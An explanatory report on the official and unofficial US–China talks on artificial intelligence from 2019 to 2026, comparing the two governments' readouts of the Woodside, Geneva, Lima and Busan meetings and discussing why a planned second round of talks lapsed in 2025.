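# Official and unofficial talks between the United States and China on artificial intelligence

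## Who talks to whom, and a short chronology

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2019 people from the two countries have met to discuss its risks. The first meetings were unofficial talks between scholars and former officials, which committed no one to anything. Official talks followed in November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in Woodside, California. In May 2024 the two governments sent delegations to Geneva for a first round of official talks on AI alone. In 2026 Xi met President Donald Trump in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. At the Washington meeting in September, they agreed to set up a bilateral AI dialogue and an incident channel, a line of communication for serious AI incidents.

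Trust plays little part in these talks, according to R. David Edelman, a former US official who has taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts for seven years. In *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from Brookings, the Washington think tank that runs the American side of those unofficial talks, he says the two governments distrust each other on AI as on much else. But he says both fear that AI will help non-state actors, such as criminal gangs or terrorists, build biological weapons or break into computer networks, and that both worry about stumbling into a conflict neither wants.

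Most of the meetings are private. Outsiders learn about them from the texts governments publish and from what participants choose to disclose, so readers need to know whom each participant was speaking for.

### The three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by the participants' official standing. Track one means talks between officials who speak for their governments. These participants can promise whatever their governments have authorised, and the other side may hold the state to those promises. According to *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, a guide from the United States Institute of Peace, a private citizen whom a government appoints can also do track-one work, as former president Jimmy Carter has done.

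Track two means talks between people outside government, often former officials and scholars, who cannot commit their states. Participants can promise only personal effort, such as writing a paper or briefing an official back home. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981.

In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials attend in a private capacity alongside people from outside government. The officials can promise to take an idea back to their ministry, but they cannot make commitments on its behalf.

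Nonbinding talks still have uses. In USIP interviews, the institute's specialists describe officials using track 1.5 meetings to test the other side's reaction to a proposal before it enters the official process. The meetings also maintain some contact if official talks break down. Ideas reach governments through confidential briefings and memos, or through speeches and newspaper articles. Occasionally an unofficial process becomes official. The talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began on track two and ended on track one. Edelman makes the more modest argument that officials rarely have time for long dialogues and fifty-page studies, and that a track-two group can do this work for them while the governments keep "total deniability" about the results.

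The tracks are not sharply divided. The book *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* finds no satisfactory definition of track two, because the people involved include complete outsiders, non-officials very close to their governments, and officials acting privately (track 1.5, in the terms used here). Talks on AI involve the same range of people. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who interviews Edelman in the podcast, helped to run Xi's previous state visit to the United States while working in government. On the Chinese side, many research institutes have ties to the state, and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, reports that Western researchers wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or an official one. But a scholar close to the state is also better placed to carry a message to it.

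### What comes out of a meeting

A readout is one government's own published account of a meeting. The other government cannot veto it, so two readouts of the same meeting may differ, and sometimes only one exists. When The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* described the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026, China had published a readout that included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the United States had not yet published its own.

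The White House often issues its version as a fact sheet, a list of results written for American readers. Its fact sheet on the Washington summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), opens with the words "Delivering for Americans". The American and Chinese accounts of the same agreement can also use different terms. The fact sheet uses "super intelligence" (SI), as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported, while the Chinese text uses "AI". Since September 2026, "super intelligence" has been the Trump administration's official term for artificial intelligence in general, not only for AI that surpasses humans.

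A joint statement is a single text that both governments agree to and publish. It is better evidence of agreement than a pair of readouts because each side can strike out what it does not accept, though this often leaves the text vague. After the Washington summit, the two governments published separate lists, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* called the one-page Chinese text "light on details".

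A deliverable is a concrete result, prepared in advance, that leaders can announce at a summit. The incident channel is an example. On 20 September 2026, a few days before Xi reached the White House, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for national security incidents, The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade* reported. By the end of the week, both governments' lists included a communication channel for AI incidents.

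Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's version, combines deliverables and understandings in one list, and its eight items are not equally concrete. They include a tariff reduction on 30 billion dollars' worth of goods and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta, but also a shared recollection that the countries were allies in the Second World War. The AI item falls in between. It schedules the next exchange of views for November 2026, but the countries have only agreed to establish a channel and do not yet have one they can use.

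Many unofficial dialogues follow the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that formally adopted it in 1927, according to RFF's *Chatham House Rule*. Under the Rule, as Chatham House words it, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, what organisation the speaker belongs to, or who else attended. The content itself is not secret, though people sometimes assume it is, and organisers who want more protection can hold the event off the record instead. Because speakers are not identified, readers cannot judge how much weight a remark deserves. If a participant reports that someone accepted a limit on military AI, for example, readers will not learn whether that person was a retired general with friends in high command or a junior researcher.

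### The American and Chinese bodies

Neither government has a single agency in charge of AI. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis by the China centre of the New York-based Asia Society, describes the agencies on each side and is the source for most of the description that follows.

The White House's National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, jointly led the American delegation in Geneva with the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Office of the National Cyber Director, also part of the White House, had a large part in drafting a June 2026 executive order on testing frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The State Department conducts diplomacy and has an arms control bureau. The Treasury had little to do with AI until recently. It became involved through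 Bessent, who leads the trade negotiations with China from which the new AI dialogue grew.

The Commerce Department has an awkward combination of roles. It administers export controls, the US rules that limit the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related technology to China. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let CAISI evaluate their models, but CAISI cannot license a model or stop its release. The center was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and older documents use that name.

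On the Chinese side the Foreign Ministry is the most visible. Its department for North America and Oceania led the delegation in Geneva, and it speaks for China in international discussions of AI. Asia Society doubts that it can do much more, since it lacks the technical staff and the rank to direct the agencies that regulate AI at home. Three of those agencies come up often:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and algorithms. Companies have to go through its filing and registration system before they offer a generative AI service.
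- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) deals with research funding and innovation policy, and one of its vice ministers has at times represented China at international meetings on AI safety, including the one in Paris in 2025.

He Lifeng, the vice-premier who met Bessent in New York, stands above the ministries and runs the trade negotiations with the United States.

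China has no agency equivalent to CAISI. The closest is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutes and does no testing itself, although several of its members do. The main university to know is Tsinghua, in Beijing. Its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) partners with Brookings in the longest-running unofficial dialogue on AI between the two countries, which has held twelve rounds by China Focus' count.

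Asia Society expects that which agency each government puts in charge of the new dialogue will show how it thinks about the problem. On that reading, their thinking had already changed by September 2026. Both sides had sent diplomats and security staff to Geneva, but tariff negotiators led the talks in New York.

### Chronology

| Date | Meeting | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | First Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security | Scholars and former officials (track two) |
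| 15 November 2023 | Woodside, California | Biden and Xi |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva, first intergovernmental dialogue on AI | Delegations of officials |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi |
| 30 October 2025 | Busan, South Korea | Trump and Xi |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing, state visit | Trump and Xi |
| 20 September 2026 | New York, talks on AI, trade and investment | Bessent and He Lifeng |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington, state visit | Trump and Xi |
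| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit | Trump and Xi |
| 14–15 December 2026 (expected) | Miami, at the G20 summit | Trump and Xi |

Geneva was the only official meeting devoted entirely to AI. At the others, AI was one of many subjects, including trade, Iran and narcotics, and the published accounts cover it briefly. Xinhua's list of September 2026, for example, has three sentences on AI.

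The last entry is a meeting between Trump and Xi that has not yet taken place. In May 2026, *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from CSIS, another Washington think tank, predicted four meetings between the two leaders within the year, and three have taken place. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported in November that they expected to meet again in Miami. The G20 summit there opens on 14 December at Trump's Doral golf resort, according to The Straits Times' *Russia's Putin not expected at G-20 summit in US, says Trump*.

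### The kinds of evidence

The evidence on these talks varies in how directly it shows what happened in them. Official texts come first, starting with those from 2023 and 2024. They are reliable on what a government wanted to say in public, but much less so on what the other side accepted. For the talks that observers expected in 2025, reports from unnamed officials matter more, though readers can seldom check them. The official texts on the 2026 summits come next, followed by the question of how AI got onto the leaders' agendas. Participants and specialists can fill some of the gaps, though they often benefit if the talks look useful. The unofficial dialogues have also published papers and a glossary, which record what experts could agree on without binding anyone. Studies comparing the two countries' policy documents are less direct evidence, as is the history of earlier talks and hotlines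 between rival powers. Theories of secret diplomacy, which bear on why governments might prefer to leave the content of such talks unclear, come last.

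## Official statements on the talks of 2023 and 2024

The two governments issued no joint statement after Woodside, Geneva or Lima. Each wrote its own account, so it is useful to compare the two accounts of each meeting.

### Woodside, November 2023

The White House's account of the Woodside summit, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), has one sentence on AI. It says the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety "through U.S.-China government talks".

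The matching sentence in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) is looser. The presidents agreed to "promote and strengthen dialogue and cooperation" in various areas, including "China-U.S. government talks on AI" and a working group on narcotics.

Both governments announced that official talks on AI would take place. The White House said their purpose was to deal with risk. The Chinese text gives no purpose and never uses the words "risk" or "safety" in connection with AI. In it, Xi lists AI next to climate change as an emerging area of common interest. According to the ministry, Biden also offered to strengthen cooperation on AI, but the American readout does not mention this offer.

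Biden kept to the American framing when he spoke to reporters afterwards. In the White House's *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California* (2023), he listed AI last of three results, after narcotics and military contacts, and promised that experts would meet to discuss "risk and safety issues". Xinhua reported the agreement in a separate short notice, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Neither government explained who would attend the talks or what they would cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the result modest for that reason, and found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one.

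Both readouts also cover technology restrictions, though not in the passages on AI. Xi complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". Biden said the United States would continue to prevent its advanced technology from being used against it. Six months later, in Geneva, China made the same complaint about restrictions on AI specifically.

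Neither text refers to AI in weapons, although the press had forecast a pledge on autonomous weapons. *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reports that experts had told Breaking Defense before the summit that keeping AI out of nuclear command could become a point of agreement. The readouts do not show whether the Americans proposed this at Woodside and failed, or never proposed it.

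### Geneva, May 2024

Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the Geneva meeting, according to the Reuters reporters Martina and Hunnicutt in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. A few days before the meeting, American officials briefed the press and tried to lower expectations. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024) quoted one of them as saying, "We're not looking to develop a joint statement." They also ruled out joint research and any bargaining over "technology protection policies", which include the export controls. Asked about AI and nuclear weapons, they declined to prejudge the agenda. But Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), which covered a press call before the talks, reported that the delegates were expected to discuss military and national security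 uses of AI.

The lack of a joint statement after Geneva is poor evidence that the talks went badly, because the Americans had already said in this briefing that they did not want one.

The White House statement after the meeting names the two delegations by agency:

- **United States:** the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The leaders were Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department.
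- **China:** the Foreign Ministry, the science and industry ministries (MOST and MIIT), the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission, which is a powerful economic planning body, and the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission.

China's account lists the same agencies as the White House's but also names China's lead official, Yang Tao, who heads the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. It lists Yang, Center and Chhabra as co-chairs. The department posted the account on its WeChat blog, and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated it.

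Neither list includes a defence ministry. The White House introduced the Chinese bodies it named with the word "including", so its list may be incomplete, but China's own list has no military body either. Any discussion of military AI therefore probably took place without uniformed officers or defence officials.

The accounts agree on little except that the two sides explained their views to each other. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive", and China called it "in-depth", "professional" and "constructive". Diplomats often use "candid" for a meeting with open disagreement, but the White House used almost the same phrase for the talks in Woodside and Lima, so the word is weak evidence of open disagreement in Geneva.

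Each government then reported a complaint that does not appear in the other's account. The Americans had raised "concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". They did not explain what kind of misuse they meant or who else was responsible, as SecurityWeek's *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites ‘Misuse’ of AI by China* pointed out. China said it had protested against American "restrictions and pressure" on AI. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), an analysis from a Singapore school of international studies, took this as a clear reference to export controls.

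The two countries also disagreed about where to set global rules for AI. China wanted the United Nations to have the leading role, and said it was willing to work with other countries, including the United States, on a global framework. The White House wrote about building "global consensus" on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and did not mention the UN. SecurityWeek observed that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States.

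The tone of the Chinese account depends partly on the translator. In Geopolitechs's translation, China expressed a "stern stance" on "restrictions and pressure". CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government carried on its English website, uses "solemn position" and "restrictions and repression", and describes the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI. The Chinese term literally means "main channel", which is a slightly weaker claim than "leading role" because it leaves room for smaller channels.

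On points of agreement, China reported that both sides saw opportunities as well as risks in AI and recommitted themselves to what the presidents had decided at the Woodside summit, which China calls the San Francisco summit. The White House reported only that the United States had affirmed the need for open lines of communication, and did not say that China had done the same. Neither statement gave a date for a second round.

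According to a later Reuters story in ThePrint, the Geneva talks were believed not to have touched on nuclear decision-making, though the story did not attribute that belief to anyone. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026), Biden's former national security adviser, concedes that Geneva produced no significant results but maintains that the two sides identified "critical areas of risk that required further work". Neither government named any such areas in 2024.

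### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The bilateral talks produced no common text, but in 2024 each country led a resolution on AI through the UN General Assembly, and the other co-sponsored it.

The UN General Assembly adopted the American resolution, its first on AI, without a vote on 21 March 2024, before the Geneva talks. China was among the 123 co-sponsors, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The resolution promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as a means to sustainable development. According to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, it sets out goals and principles but creates no rules, begins no process towards a treaty and proposes no form of international governance.

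China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), followed on 1 July, and the United States co-sponsored it. Bloomberg (2024) described it as largely symbolic. The text is mostly about helping developing countries build and use AI through training, shared knowledge and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". Its preamble reaffirms the American resolution by name.

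Two passages in the resolution show what each government would accept. The resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. At Woodside, Xi had asked the United States to lift its sanctions and provide a similar "equal, fair and nondiscriminatory environment" for Chinese companies. The United States accepted the resolution's wording, which was nonbinding, and kept its export controls. China obtained a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in international development cooperation, which is much narrower than the role in governing AI that it had argued for in Geneva.

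Neither resolution applies to military AI, but they are decent evidence that the two governments could agree on wording even when no summit was imminent. An American official who briefed the press before the Geneva talks said the United States had "negotiated very hard" with China over the March text.

### Lima, November 2024

Only one sentence from these years matches closely in the two governments' accounts, and it came from the third meeting. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's English readout has the same wording, except that the presidents "stressed" this need. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reprints both texts.

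Other parts of the understanding on AI are harder to find in Chinese statements because the Chinese Foreign Ministry published two texts, first a readout of the summit and then *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The overview adds remarks by a spokesperson, which contain more about AI than the readout does.

| Point on AI | US readout | Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
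|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Co-sponsorship of each other's UN resolutions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International cooperation and AI for good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Need to address the risks of AI and make it safer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prudence in developing military AI | Yes | No | Yes |

The spokesperson's passage matches the American one almost clause by clause, so the two governments' negotiators had very likely agreed on the whole passage beforehand. China then left two parts of it out of its main readout and has not explained why. Someone who read only the main readout would conclude that China had agreed to less than it had.

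Strictly, the result was one agreed sentence in two separate readouts, and no document carries both names. Sullivan's essay calls it a "joint statement", and the practical difference may be small here, since the wording matches.

The sentence does not mention AI, but in each text it appears in the passage about AI, so a reader infers that "human control" means control by people and not by software. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) makes this explicit by adding the words "instead of AI". In the Chinese-language report by Xinhua correspondents 韩墨 and 杨依军 (Han Mo and Yang Yijun), the point is the last clause of a long sentence about AI governance.

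### What the nuclear sentence covers

The sentence is about the decision to use nuclear weapons, meaning the order to launch. Much of what could go wrong with AI in a nuclear crisis would happen before that order.

Neither government has publicly defined "human control" over the use of nuclear weapons, whether by setting a minimum time for the decision or by requiring a source of information that does not depend on AI. A software error could therefore start a war even if both governments kept to their statement. For example, a program that analyses satellite and radar data could wrongly report incoming missiles, and a president with only a few minutes to respond could order a launch. A leader could also approve a target or strike recommended by a program without having time to question it.

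The texts also contain nothing on verification. Sullivan's essay explains that this would be difficult because inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but it is harder to count algorithms or work out everything a given algorithm can do, so China and the United States would each have to take the other's word.

The sentence does not cover other weapons either. The US readout and the spokesperson's overview address military AI in general, but they contain only a call to develop it with care. In May 2026, *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI*, from CNAS, another Washington think tank, still listed two new areas for talks: how to put the nuclear sentence into practice, and AI in conventional weapons.

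Finally, the sentence affirms a need, which is weaker than making a promise. Later descriptions tend to make it stronger than it was. In a television interview on PBS, Sullivan said the two countries had agreed that they "would ensure" that AI never received the decision. CNAS wrote that Xi agreed that humans would "always" make it. Those may be fair accounts of what the negotiators intended.

### How the governments reached it

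The United States committed to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons in 2022, before the AI talks began. In June 2023, Sullivan suggested that the nuclear powers might require "a human in the loop" for the command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. In early May 2024, shortly before the Geneva talks, a State Department official publicly urged China to match the American commitment, according to RSIS.

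In September 2024 China seemed to reject the idea. A conference on military AI in Seoul adopted a nonbinding "Blueprint for Action" that said humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not sign it, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. About 60 of the roughly 100 countries present supported it, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Two months later Xi accepted the sentence in Lima.

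When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed, he said that he could not speak for Chinese decision-making and that they would have to ask Beijing, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). One possible explanation is the difference in wording. The Seoul text, as GZERO Media quotes it, required human control and involvement "for all actions" concerning the employment of nuclear weapons, which could include the early stages described above, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. China may also have preferred to give the assurance directly to the United States at a summit rather than as one of dozens of signatories. The published texts are consistent with either explanation or both.

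Sullivan attributes the difficulty more to politics than to wording. He writes that China is "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would distance itself slightly from Russia by discussing AI and nuclear security with the United States. As the chief American negotiator, Sullivan has an interest in showing that the result was hard to get, and no Chinese official has published a comparable account.

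Sullivan has also given two figures for how long the negotiations took, "more than a year" in the essay and "nearly a year" in the PBS interview. CNAS describes "a year of grinding diplomacy". The Woodside and Lima meetings were a year and a day apart. If the longer figure is right, the Americans were already negotiating when the presidents met at Woodside, and the Woodside readouts left out a proposal that China had not yet accepted. If the shorter one is right, the negotiations began after that meeting. Sullivan's remark in Lima fits both: "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

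Sullivan told the reporters he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He described a longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field, and he called the sentence a place to start. He could not say whether anyone would build on it. Trump had won the presidential election earlier that month, and Sullivan said the incoming administration had given no assurances about any of the results from Lima.

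### What texts like these can prove

Official accounts are good evidence that a subject came up, especially when both governments mention it. A claim by only one government is weaker evidence, but still useful. For example, the White House had little reason to invent its claim that it had complained about the misuse of AI, because officials from six Chinese agencies were present and could have denied it.

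Matching language is stronger evidence because it shows that both governments accepted the same words at the time, as they did with the nuclear sentence and the two UN resolutions. The governments may still have understood the words differently, and neither necessarily changed any plan or weapon because of them.

The amount of space a readout gives a topic doesn't show how long officials discussed it. The American account of the Woodside meeting, where the presidents and their teams talked for several hours, has one sentence on AI, which could cover a minute of discussion or much more. The Geneva talks were entirely about AI, but neither statement records how long they lasted. The closest thing to a figure is Sullivan's phrase "extended session."

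Refusals are the hardest to find because neither government publishes the proposals that the other turned down. China's refusal in Seoul is public because other countries signed and it did not, but a bilateral meeting has no list of signatures. Officials also tend to report their own side's words and leave out the replies. When a reporter in Lima asked about the presidents' closing exchange, Sullivan described what Biden had said, then added that he made it "a habit not to share what President Xi says in response".

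## The talks expected in 2025

The Geneva talks ended without a date for another meeting. Three months later, on 27 and 28 August 2024, Sullivan met Wang Yi outside Beijing, and they agreed in principle to hold a second round of official talks on AI. That round did not take place in 2024 or 2025. The agreement is the only known official basis, and a weak one, for expecting AI talks in 2025.

### What the two sides agreed in August 2024

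The firmest wording on a second round of AI talks comes from Chinese sources. According to the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), the two sides agreed on two "institutional arrangements": a video call between theatre commanders, the officers who direct each military's operations in a region, and a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The next evening, Yang Tao, who had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, told reporters that the round would happen "in due course" (CGTN, 2024). The two phrases are probably translations of the same Chinese phrase.

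The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) does not mention a second round of AI talks. According to the readout, Sullivan and Wang discussed "progress and next steps" on what the presidents had agreed at Woodside, with "AI safety and risk" as the last of three examples. It does confirm the commanders' call, which China had mentioned in the same sentence as the AI talks.

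Sullivan went a little further when speaking to reporters on 29 August. In the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), he listed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" among the subjects of some fourteen hours of meetings, but he did not say the two sides had agreed to hold that round. When a Chinese reporter then asked what the administration hoped to achieve with China before January, Sullivan named narcotics and military contacts but not AI.

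The United States and China both acknowledged that they had discussed a second round of talks, but only China described it as agreed. Neither government appears to have ever published a date, place or agenda for it.

After the commanders' call, the White House reported that both sides welcomed "engagements between theater commanders" when the presidents met in Lima that November, but neither government's readout of the meeting mentions a second round of talks on AI. The American text and the one from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), both describe the earlier AI dialogue as "candid and constructive" without saying when it would continue.

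The "appropriate time" mentioned in August for the second round of talks could have been the autumn of 2024, while Biden was still in office. The round was left for 2025 only because the two governments had not held it before Trump took over on 20 January.

### How the round lapsed

The clearest Chinese account is *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), by four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. It says that after Trump's return the "originally scheduled" second round "was not launched as planned", although the consensus between the leaders remained. This wording suggests a timetable, and the two governments may have had a private one, but neither the paper nor the official texts of August 2024 give a date. The paper places the lapse after the change of administration but does not say that the change caused it.

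Sullivan blames the new administration. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he recalls telling Trump's incoming team that "they should really pick up that dialogue". He says their view was "far more laissez-faire" and they did not seem particularly interested. This account relies on his memory of a private conversation and was published sixteen months afterwards. He had also helped to build the dialogue that his successors let drop.

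Sullivan also urged cooperation in public at the time, which supports part of his account. With three days left in office, he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that Trump, like Biden, should try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI. The article does not mention a second round, and neither does Sullivan's January 2026 essay, which discusses both Geneva and Lima and calls for "sustained, senior-level diplomacy". If he had regarded the August agreement as a firm commitment that Trump had broken, the essay would have been a natural place to say so.

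As of April 2025, the new administration had "not yet indicated" whether it planned to continue the dialogue, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025). Camp and Bachman wrote the paper for Sandia National Laboratories, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, so they would probably have known of any public decision.

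Neither government seems to have announced a cancellation. The best evidence that no official round took place later in 2025 is a July 2026 Washington Examiner article, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which cited Reuters and described the coming talks as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

### The reasons offered for the lapse

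The best-documented explanation is that the new administration had other priorities. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* recounts that within hours of taking office, Trump revoked a Biden order that had required AI developers to give the government their safety test results before releasing a model. On 23 January 2025 he signed a replacement whose stated policy was to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI.

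These documents show the administration's priorities, but not why it let the talks with China lapse. As Camp and Bachman describe them, the orders deal with domestic policy and do not settle whether to negotiate with Beijing. A government can be reluctant to regulate its own companies and still talk to a rival about accidents or terrorism, as this administration agreed to do in 2026.

The link between the priorities and the lapse is therefore a matter of opinion, though several informed people share it. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that many people expected Trump to restart the dialogue, but that Washington stayed "relatively lukewarm" and the real bargaining over AI concerned chips and computing power. Sullivan, in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), says that Trump sees China "through an economic lens, not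 through a strategic lens". Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a race that only one country could win.

A second explanation is the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025. In *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?*, a New York Times article reprinted by News Times, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Washington had been relaxed about discussing safety with China partly because it was confident of its lead. DeepSeek showed that Chinese AI could affect American national security, and the article adds that this hardened Washington's competitive attitude.

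The timing only partly supports Singer's view that the model's release helped to end the dialogue. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration, when the second round had already gone almost five months without a date. Trump revoked Biden's order that same day, too soon for it to have been a response to R1. The administration did talk of "winning the race", and fear of Chinese AI may well have made officials less willing to talk about safety. But the administration's attitude did not harden in every respect. It later allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip that it had previously restricted, a decision Sullivan criticises in the interview with The Wire China.

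The third explanation, that the talks lapsed because the posts responsible for them disappeared, has the least evidence. Chhabra and Center held these posts on the American side. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) identifies them as the leaders of the Geneva delegation, but it dates from May 2024 and can't show what happened to either post in 2025. White House staff normally leave with their president, so the channel very likely lost at least some of the people who knew it. It is not established whether the administration abolished the posts, left them empty or filled them with people who had other instructions.

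By May 2026, months before the New York talks, trade negotiators were already handling AI for both sides, according to Reuters reporting that Fudan University's researchers cite. This suggests that the Geneva channel was no longer working by then, but the trade negotiators' role could as easily have resulted from the channel's lapse as caused it.

All three explanations concern Washington, but a second round also needed China's agreement. China's wording on the timing had left it free to wait, and some Chinese experts did not want the talks at all. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who favours engagement and has joined many discussions with American scholars, says in the News Times article that many Chinese scholars were sceptical, especially those in security and defence. They took Trump's loosening of domestic AI rules as proof that American talk of safety was a trap to slow China down.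 If officials in Beijing agreed, they had little reason to press for a date. But Jiang was describing scholars, and no published document shows whether the Chinese government asked for the round in 2025 or was content to go without it.

### Paris, Shanghai and the United Nations

The two countries did meet in 2025 at conferences with many other governments, where their positions diverged further. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "paralyze" the development of AI. China signed the summit's closing declaration, and the United States did not. Camp and Bachman took Vance's remarks as a sign that the administration might prefer to move away from governing AI through large groups of countries.

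In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, possibly with its headquarters in that city. The proposal was open to all countries rather than an offer of bilateral talks, which was consistent with the position China had taken in Geneva. The American government was sceptical of broad international bodies and was unlikely to join one that China had designed.

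The United Nations General Assembly also created a new forum that year, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first session was not held until July 2026, so it could not have replaced the missing bilateral round in 2025. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, that session was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states together with companies, scholars and engineers. Such a gathering can discuss principles, but it is a poor place for two militaries or security agencies to share their concerns with each other.

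Other suggestions for 2025 never became plans. Camp and Bachman proposed an official dialogue on military AI and a summit with AI "at the top of the agenda". They noted that Trump had expressed interest in visiting China within his first hundred days, but he did not go until May 2026. Unofficial meetings continued, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) published recommendations to both governments that were agreed at an October 2025 meeting on the digital economy. No agenda for official talks on governing AI in 2025 appears to be public. Officials may have drafted one and kept it private, but there is no evidence that they did.

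### Busan, October 2025

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, for the first time in Trump's second term. Trade dominated the meeting, which followed months of tariffs and Chinese threats to withhold rare earths, metals needed for many electronics and weapons.

AI appears in one sentence of the Chinese readout. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi saw "good potential" for cooperation on illegal immigration and telecom fraud, money laundering, artificial intelligence and infectious diseases. He added that the responsible departments should strengthen their dialogue, but the passage does not mention the second round. It also does not specify what the two countries might do together on AI, or whether Xi had in mind risk or something more commercial. A year earlier in Lima, Xi had named AI alongside climate change as a global challenge, whereas the list in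 Busan consisted mostly of law enforcement issues.

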